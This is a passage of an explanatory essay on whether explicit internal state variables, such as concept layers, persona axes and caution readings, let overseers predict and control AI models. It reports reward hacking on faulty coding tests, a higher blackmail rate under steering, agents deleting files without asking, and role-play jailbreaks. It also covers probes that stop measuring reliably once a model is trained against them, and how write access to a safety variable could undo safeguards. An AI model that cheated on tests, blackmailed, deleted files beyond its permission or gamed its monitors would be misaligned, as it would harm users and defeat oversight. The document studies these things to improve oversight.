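| Strain | Sessions | Sessions that went wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Low | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |

An alarm for high strain catches 15 of the 20 failures, or 75%, but 85% of its alarms are false. It is still useful because reviewers who read only the flagged sessions find a failure in about one of every seven, compared with one in 50 if they pick sessions at random. The catch rate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 failures, and its 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 91%.

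The alarm misses five failures. Suppose ten of the low-strain sessions involved deleting files, and all five missed failures were among those ten. Without any information, the uncertainty about whether a session goes wrong is 0.141 bits. Knowing the strain reduces it to 0.106 bits, and also knowing which low-strain sessions involved deleting files reduces it to 0.071 bits. That fact about the request reduces the uncertainty about as much as the state does, so the state is far from sufficient to predict whether a session goes wrong.

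Failures are 27 times as common when strain is high, but this doesn't prove that strain causes them. Broken tools could have both raised strain and led to mistakes in those 100 sessions, and the table would look the same. This is a realistic worry because Springdrift calculates its desperation reading partly from tool failures.

The overseer could separate the two explanations by running another 100 sessions with broken tools while holding strain low. About one session should go wrong if strain causes the failures, and about 15 if broken tools cause them directly. Eight failures would suggest that both contribute. The overseer could also hold strain high in ordinary sessions to test whether it causes failures when the tools work.

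Strain can work as an alarm for as long as it correlates with mistakes. But if strain is only a by-product of broken tools, a software update that hides tool errors from the state calculation would lower the readings without preventing any mistakes, and so would training the agent to keep its strain low.

### Networks that predict through named concepts

The closest tested case is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues put into its current form in 2020. A neural network first scores an input on a fixed list of concepts, and a second, often very simple function then predicts the answer from those scores alone.

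A standard test uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. Researchers usually keep 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are black. The network's first stage learns from the concept labels and the second from the species labels. A person can see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that the network got wrong.

The list of scores plays the role of S. The second stage receives nothing else, so the answer depends on the input only through the scores. This seems to guarantee sufficiency, but the scores carry more information than whether each concept is present, a flaw that *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) identifies.

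#### Leakage

This extra information is called leakage. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a score of 0.90 for photos of crows and 0.94 for photos of ravens. A person reads both scores as "yes". If the second stage multiplies the score by 100 and has its dividing line between crow and raven at 0.92, it is 88% confident of "crow" for the first photo and 88% confident of "raven" for the second. The wings are the same color in both photos, so their color didn't decide the answer.

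The behavior is therefore predictable from the exact scores but not from the concepts they are named after. I(Y; X | S) is zero when S stands for the exact scores, but not when S stands for the yes-or-no concepts that a person understands.

The extra information can be about the final answer, as with the crows and ravens, or about another concept. For example, the score for "black wings" might also encode the shape of the beak. Researchers count either case as leakage only if the score is more informative than the true concept label would be. Black wings do make some species more likely, so a score that reflects only this isn't leaking.

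A forum post, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, reports that bird classifiers with both stages trained together put extra information mainly into concepts that rarely change from photo to photo. An overseer would probably ignore such a concept because it almost always has the same value. The encoding was very similar from run to run when only the concept layer started from different random values, but not when the whole network did. An auditor who found the hidden code in one model could therefore start by looking for the same code in closely related models.

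Accurate concept scores can still leak, because a score can predict its concept well and also carry other information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate leakage directly. Leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete, because training rewards correct answers and the network can produce more of them by passing the missing information through the scores.

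Recent models also bypass the bottleneck entirely because of a "linearity problem", according to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the concept scores are weighted sums of an image network's features, and the answer is a weighted sum of the scores. The answer is then a weighted sum of the features. If there are at least as many independent scores as features, the second step can undo the first, and the model can be just as accurate with random directions in place of the concepts.

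### Side channels and the cost of closing them

Some designers deliberately add a second path that gives the final stage unnamed numbers, calculated directly from the input, in addition to the named concepts. This side channel raises accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, but a person who reads the concepts no longer sees everything the answer depends on.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measured this dependence by running each model in two ways. They ran it normally, and again with the side channel's content made independent of the input, so that only the concepts could carry information about the input. Their score is the share of predictions that are the same in both runs. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 60%.

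They then added the difference between the modes to the training loss:

loss = task error + α × concept error + β × (difference between the two modes)

A larger β pushes the model to rely on its concepts. The tests used CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photos with labels such as "gray hair", and a task in which the network adds two handwritten digits.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on the digit task, where the concepts are the digits themselves and contain everything needed for the sum. A side channel that a designer adds for exceptional inputs may therefore be used heavily for routine ones too.

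The penalty sometimes lowered scores only slightly. A simple model that judged whether a celebrity was young scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the model's largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers until the penalty shifted them to concepts such as gray hair.

On the digit task, models with a neural network as the final stage could be accurate without using the side channel. Models with a simple, readable final stage were accurate only if they depended on it. XOR, which is true when exactly one of two concepts is true, shows why. A weighted sum of the two concepts with a threshold can't compute XOR, but the side channel can carry "first without second" and "second without first", which the final stage only has to add. The model needs the side channel even though no concept is missing, because the readable stage can't do this calculation alone. Making the final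 stage easier to read can therefore move more of the calculation into the side channel, where it is hidden.

Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond strongly to corrected concepts and still take much of its information from the side channel. A variable can therefore give an overseer good control without fully explaining the model's behavior. Their score doesn't detect leakage, because the concept scores can carry hidden information in both modes.

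### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these models have no real bottleneck, because training makes each unit predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. They propose a training penalty that discourages this.

In 2021, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues had already examined which parts of an image affect each concept score and found that even accurate scores didn't always depend only on features of the concept itself. Almudévar and colleagues, among others, also argue that leakage makes corrections less reliable. Overwriting a score may change the hidden information along with the concept.

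*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are almost never complete outside the laboratory, and that a model with an incomplete list is too inaccurate to use without leakage. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies information that the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that changes when a person corrects a concept.

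His main example is a bird classifier with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. Its training included an extra loss that measured its errors when all the named concepts had their true values. He compared it with a model that had the same 22 concepts and very little leakage.

| Measure | With 500 unnamed units | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (100% is perfect, 50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

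The leaky model also improved more when people corrected its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.31 units on average, nearly as many as the lists from two concepts-only models trained from different starting points (4.45). Without the extra loss, they shared only 2.01. Even in an ordinary network with no concept training, applying the loss to 22 units as if they were concepts made them usable for corrections, with an average concept score of 80.8%.

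Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested a related design in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, with unnamed yes-or-no units that can change along with the concepts. If "black wings" and an unnamed unit tend to rise together, correcting the first also shifts the second. They compared this design with a model that passes on only yes-or-no concepts, and with a simple classifier that receives the true concept labels.

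| Task | Concepts only | Concepts and unnamed units | Classifier with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 69.6% | 71.8% | 100% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% | 84.9% |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 92.3% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 68.2% | 91.8% | 76.2% |

The unnamed units added little when the list of concepts was complete, but they added 23.6 points when the list had nine animal concepts. In that case, the model beat even the classifier given the correct value of every listed concept, so it must have used information from outside the list. When the model had 500 unnamed units and was trained without the extra loss, correcting its concepts barely changed its accuracy. Adding the loss made the corrections work well again.

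The defence makes a good case that leaky models can be accurate and correctable, but it is much weaker on prediction, which is what an overseer needs from a log. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that people can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that an incomplete concept list causes this problem with or without leakage. This reply confuses predicting the right answer with predicting the model's answer. His measure of completeness, I(Y; X | C), takes Y to be the true species and C to be the true concepts, whereas for an overseer Y is what the model does. A classifier that receives only 22 yes-or-no concepts may misidentify more than half the birds, but anyone who knows those 22 values can work out exactly what it will answer.

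The overlap among the largest weights is also inconclusive, because five concepts with weights of 2 can contribute at most 10 points to an answer, while 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.1 can contribute 50. The unnamed units in the bird classifier evidently mattered, since accuracy was 25.7 percentage points higher with them. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections less reliable when inputs differ from the training data, which is when an overseer would most want to rely on them.

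Whether leakage is harmless depends on what the state is used for. A doctor who wants accurate advice and a way to add what the model missed may reasonably choose the leaky version. But someone who wants to certify that a model never acts in a certain way while a variable is below a threshold can't do so with the leaky version unless the unnamed part is also controlled.

### A concept layer in a language model

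The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) placed a concept layer between the transformer and the step that scores possible tokens. Each concept adds a fixed direction in proportion to its activity, so every token's score is an exact sum of contributions. An active concept therefore always enters the calculation, whereas information that a probe finds may not.

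The loss in performance was modest. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In trials with smaller models, the loss from the concept layer didn't grow with model size, and larger models sent more of each prediction through their concepts. This is encouraging evidence that readable parts don't have to make a large model perform much worse.

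However, Steerling-8B's output also depends on more than the concepts its developers named in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* lists about 33,000 of those concepts, about 100,000 that the model found during training, and a residual for everything else. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, on average over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer, but that figure includes the concepts found during training.

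A high share doesn't mean that the concepts decide every token. Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions:

| Source of the score | "Ask first" | "Delete the file" |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Residual | 0 | 1.6 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The concepts supply 85% of all the points and favor asking, but the agent deletes the file. An overseer who read only the concepts would have predicted the wrong action. Because Steerling's sums are exact, software can easily find such cases by flagging every token whose ranking changes when the residual is left out. But the record covers 133,000 concepts at every token, so it is much longer than the short log that makes explicit states attractive.

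### States that sit beside an open path

Concept bottleneck models leak information even though their designers tried to send everything through the named variables, and most designs with an added state don't attempt this. HormoneT5's decoder still receives whatever the encoder detected, and E-STEER adds three emotional settings to activations that already contain the whole prompt. In Springdrift, the state is one line among many in the model's context. The input can therefore change what these systems do without changing the state.

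In a few of the earlier designs, the state carries all of the effect that one part of the input has on the output. In Costacurta's task-switching network, the task's identity affects the output only through three signals, and in FiLM's image network, the question affects it only through gains and shifts. If those numbers are held fixed, changing the task label or the question can't change the output. The same isn't true of the angle or the image, which enter the networks separately.

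Partial sufficiency could be a realistic aim for a language model. For example, a designer might want the user's claimed authority to affect an agent only through a permission variable. But the claim is also in the prompt, where attention can use it directly, so the designer would have to remove it from the text or test whether it still affects the agent without going through the variable.

An auditor can test any added state in a similar way, by collecting sessions with the same reading and comparing what the model did. For example, at a caution level of 0.9, an agent might delete files without asking in 0.1% of ordinary requests but in 20% of requests that a user calls urgent. The reading then can't serve as a safety rating without information about the request. For a more general test, the auditor can train one predictor of failure on the state alone and another on the state and the transcript.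 If the second is clearly better on new sessions, the state isn't sufficient to predict failure. A lack of improvement doesn't show that the state is sufficient, because the second predictor may have missed something in the transcript.

An incomplete state can still help an auditor choose which sessions to read, notice that a new version differs from the old one, and form a hypothesis about why a failure happened. But an auditor can't use it to guarantee that the model won't do a particular thing while the reading is low. The five failures at low strain in the invented log rule out that guarantee, and a log without them would only have shown that such failures were rare among the requests so far.

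A variable can limit a model's behavior only if the model's actions depend on a check of that variable. The scorecard in *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* does this in part. It keeps any thought with a negative total out of the context, but a harmful thought still gets in if the heads rate it wrongly. Ordinary software can enforce a stricter limit. If a file tool blocks every deletion while a permission variable is 0, no prompt can make the agent delete a file with that tool. This check doesn't use the model's internal state, so the permission variable doesn't show what the model was trying to do.

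## What happens when an overseer changes or limits the state?

A permission check can stop a model from deleting a file, but it doesn't change how likely the model is to try. To change that, an overseer has to act on the model's state. They can set the state to a chosen value, cap it, correct it by feedback, or train the model to keep it in range.

Suppose a model's caution readings over four steps would be 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 without intervention. The table shows how the first three acts would affect these readings.

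| Act | Readings |
|---|---|
| Set caution to 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Keep caution from falling below 0.6 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Aim for 0.7 and correct each step by half of the previous step's error | 0.9, 0.6, 0.45, 0.93 |

Setting the value removes all variation, including any that was useful. The limit changes only the reading of 0.4. Feedback acts one step late, so it barely helps when caution drops and later raises a reading that was already high enough. Training changes the weights, so the model produces different readings before anyone intervenes.

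### Setting some values and leaving others

Setting a variable may not be the simplest of the four, because training adapted the rest of the network to the combinations of values that normally occur together. Suppose a final stage adds the scores for concepts A and B, and the sum should be 1. The true values are 1 for A and 0 for B, but the network scores both at 0.5.

| Scores in use | A | B | Sum | Squared error |
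|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A corrected | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Both corrected | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The two mistakes cancel, so correcting only one makes the answer worse. If B is an unnamed number that carries leaked information, nobody knows its proper value, so the overseer can't correct the second mistake.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often correcting only some of a model's concepts raises its loss, using the CUB bird photos. They built 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained models that had unnamed units in addition to the listed concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, and counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose above its starting level at any point.

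One group of models was trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which covers only the fully corrected state. Correcting all 50 concepts lowered these models' loss by 0.0019 on average. But 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a harmful state, and the largest rise in loss along the way averaged 0.0054, nearly three times the final reduction. An overseer who stops after correcting three concepts could easily leave the model worse off.

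With an added penalty for any single correction that raises the loss, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4% and the average worst rise fell to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the named concepts explained less about the species. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, also prove that leakage can come arbitrarily close to meeting his conditions for being benign while corrections do arbitrarily large harm.

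The experiments used image classifiers, but the same problem could arise in a language model with several state variables. For example, an overseer who set HormoneT5's dopamine to 0.05 and left endorphins at 0.95 would give the decoder a combination that was not in any of its training targets. Moving related variables together, or including partial changes in training, would be safer.

A single variable can be unpredictable too, as when stronger "angry" steering first raised Claude's blackmail rate and then lowered it.

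### Capping one direction

A cap leaves the state alone until it crosses a threshold. Lu and colleagues call their version activation capping, although it sets a minimum. They read a model's position on the Assistant Axis as p, the component of its activations h along the axis v, and apply

h becomes h + max(0, τ − p) × v

where τ is the threshold and v has length 1. If τ is 5, a reading of 7 stays as it is, while a reading of 3 rises to 5. Everything at right angles to the axis stays the same in that layer.

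τ is the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses, some from the normal assistant and some from the model playing other characters. This is roughly the normal assistant's average reading. Capping one layer wasn't enough to have a useful effect, so the researchers capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token.

The safety test used 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. But a 60% cut from rates this high would still let roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts succeed. The team also chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these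 tests, so the figures may be somewhat too favorable.

The researchers then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found a direction in Qwen3.5-27B's activations that separates its reasoning when it decides to cheat from its reasoning when it declines to. They then set a true maximum on how far the activations could move toward cheating. The model worked on coding tasks with faulty tests that only cheating could pass, and on the original versions of the same tasks.

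| Method | Cheated on faulty tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Constant addition of −6 | 0% | 77% |
| Rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. Constant addition did about as well as capping, but a cap changes fewer tokens, which gives it fewer chances to cause side effects, and it keeps the reading within a known range. Written rules also worked, but they lost most of their benefit when the team added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to disregard them. The team didn't report the same test for the capped model, so its resistance to such a message is unknown.

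#### When a cap misses

Choosing a cap requires knowing the state's normal range, which can change with the language or task. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. The Spanish axis had a cosine similarity of 0.911 to the English one, but the Swahili axis had only 0.378. English was the only language in which the model's normal state lay above the English threshold. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter ordinary behavior in the other 30 languages, and would move the model furthest in those with little text online. Yoo and colleagues calculated these positions without running the capped model, so they don't show whether its answers would get better or worse. Meek and colleagues also had to choose new thresholds when they moved from coding to questions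 in plain language.

Some harmful behavior doesn't show up on the capped direction. Lu and colleagues found that the roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the normal assistant, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful responses, so a threshold on the axis can't separate the two. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), capping the Assistant Axis barely changed how often a model fine-tuned to give advice pushed back on users when it should have. The rate was 56% to 58% with the cap and 57% without it.

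A capped direction may also represent more than the behavior it is named after. In the work on cheating, the examples of honest reasoning often came just before the model submitted a failing solution. Pushing the model away from cheating therefore also pushes it toward ending the task, which might make it give up early on a problem it could have solved.

### Correcting by feedback

Feedback scales a correction to the size of the error. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains why this is useful in robots, where holding selected activations at a fixed value often makes the robot worse at its task because the value doesn't adapt as the surroundings change.

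Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrowed the standard controller of industrial engineering, known as PID. It adds three terms:

u(k) = K_p × r(k) + K_i × (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d × (r(k) − r(k−1))

Here r(k) is the gap between the wanted state and the actual state at step k, u(k) is the correction, and the K's are constants. The proportional term responds to the present gap. The integral term adds up past gaps, so it grows as long as the gap persists. The derivative term responds to the change in the gap and reduces the correction when the gap is closing quickly.

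Suppose the gap starts at 4, and a constant disturbance adds 1 to it at every step. The constants are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Gap | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Total correction | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.12 | 2.18 | 0.62 |

With the proportional term alone, the gap after three steps would be 2.25, and it would never fall below 2, because at that gap the correction is 1, which is just enough to cancel the disturbance. The integral term removes this leftover error but makes the state overshoot its target. The gap reaches −1.23 before returning toward zero, and without the derivative term it would reach −1.27.

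In the steering method, a "step" is a layer of the network. The gap is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of training prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods are equivalent to using only the proportional term. They tested their controller on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies and used a classifier to judge the results.

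| Method | Toxic replies, Gemma2-2B | Toxic replies, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Fixed vectors (CAA) | 1.20% | 1.82% |
| Vectors recalculated after steering earlier layers (Mean-AcT) | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| The same, with all three terms | 0.51% | 0.72% |

The controller produced less than half as many toxic replies as the fixed vectors. Its lead over Mean-AcT is less certain because the results varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between runs, but a language model used as a judge ranked the methods in the same order. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama. A large integral constant made the results unstable when the proportional constant was small, and adding a small amount of derivative action fixed this.

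However, this controller computes its vectors beforehand from averages over training prompts. It doesn't monitor the conversation, so it can't respond if a particular user pushes the model off course.

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses feedback to adjust steering during a conversation. At each token, the method measures the error, which is how far the activations are from a target, and updates a running average of recent errors. Larger values of either raise the probability of steering that token, so a long drift leads to more steering than a brief one. For example, if the base probability is 0.2, the current error is 1 and the average error is 0.5, then multiplying the errors by constants of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively gives a probability of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.45.

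In Gemma 2 2B, steering every token away from toxicity raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, a clear loss of fluency. Steering about half of the tokens by this rule raised it only to 23.9. In separate tests with fear and sadness, steering about half of the tokens produced 89% to 92% of the full effect.

The team also worked out which constants keep the loop stable. If 60% of the state carries over to the next token and one act of steering shifts it by 0.3, the proportional constant must be at most 0.6/0.3 = 2 to guarantee stability. A separate limit applies to the constant for the running average. The calculation assumes that the model responds linearly, so it can guide tuning but doesn't prove stability on real text. Some distance from the target usually remains because old errors fade from the average.

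That fading helps if the measurement fails. Suppose the reading in the PID example sticks at a gap of 4 although the true gap is zero. The integral term then grows by 0.8 at every step, and after ten steps the controller applies a correction of 10 when it should apply none. A running average would level off at 4, so the correction would stop growing.

### Training the model to stay in range

Capping and feedback have to run whenever the model runs, so a developer might prefer to train the model to keep its readings in range on its own. But a reading usually reflects more than one thing. For example, a caution probe might respond both to a plan to check with the user and to careful wording. Training that rewards a higher reading can then raise it just by making the wording more careful.

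In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the original probe stopped measuring the property reliably after training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that behavior improved and that new probes could still measure the property. A developer who trains on a probe's reading should therefore stop treating that probe as evidence until someone has checked it against behavior again. It also makes sense to keep at least one measure out of training.

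Restricting the state during training can also remove something the developer wanted. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that develop wider misconduct after training on one narrow behavior. Blocking a set of persona directions during that training cut the wider misconduct from 27.7% to zero, but the model's score for following the narrow behavior also fell from 0.902 to zero. The block may have worked mainly by preventing the model from learning.

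Another approach trains on what the model writes and leaves the internal reading out of the objective. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) penalizes departures from the original model's behavior under a reference prompt, such as the default one. In its tests, this kept newly learned habits mostly within the context where the model learned them. The internal reading could then serve as a separate check, since training didn't reward the model for changing it.

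### One variable with wide effects

A variable that affects the whole network lets an overseer correct behavior quickly. If an operator finds that 10,000 running agents delete files too readily, they can change a shared caution setting and reach every agent within seconds, while retraining would take far longer. A wrong value would spread just as quickly.

If an operator has a 1% chance each year of making a serious mistake with any given control, one shared control creates a 1% annual chance that every agent goes wrong together. With ten independent controls that each cover a tenth of the agents, the chance that at least one group goes wrong is 9.6%, but the chance that all of them do is practically zero. The expected share of affected agents is the same in both cases. With the shared control, failures are rarer but affect every agent, which is worse if harm grows faster than the number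 of agents affected. An operator can reduce this risk by trying each change on 100 agents first, though this makes changes slower.

Unauthorized access creates the same problem, because most controls that can make a model safer can also make it less safe. When Yoo and colleagues tested harmful requests framed as role-play in nine languages, Qwen gave useful help 51.1% of the time. Steering it toward the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate to 22.9%, and steering it away raised the rate to 57.7%. Someone who gained write access to a safety variable could therefore make the model less safe without changing its weights, and checking the weight file's fingerprint would not reveal the change.

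Anyone who talks to a model with Subaharan's stored mood can also change the state indirectly through their choice of words, because the software updates the mood from each exchange.

Changing a state variable may also affect behavior that its name doesn't suggest. When Meek and colleagues steered Qwen toward cheating while it wrote short stories, the characters lied more often when honesty would put them at a disadvantage. An operator who adjusted the cheating direction for coding might not think to test its effect on fiction.

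### What an audit should record

An auditor of a system with such a variable should have a record of four things:

- Who can write to it. This includes developers, operators and automatic controllers, and also users or tools whose text feeds into the calculation. Each writer needs a separate permission, and an operator who may raise caution need not be allowed to lower it.
- Its permitted range. The record should state the limits, the languages and tasks used to choose them, and the software that enforces them. If a cap acts on a direction in the activations, the record also needs the exact direction, layers and threshold for that version of the model.
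- Its history. Every change should have a time, an author, an old value and a new one, in a log that later entries can't overwrite. For a cap or a feedback loop, the log should also show how often it acted and how strongly. A cap that changed 2% of tokens in testing and changes 60% in use is a sign that the model is working in unfamiliar conditions.
- Tests across the range. Testing only the lowest and highest values would miss a peak in the middle, like the one in the "angry" experiment. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1% takes 299 trials without a failure at each setting. Eleven settings in three languages take 9,867 trials, and each additional variable tested in every combination with the first multiplies that number by eleven again.
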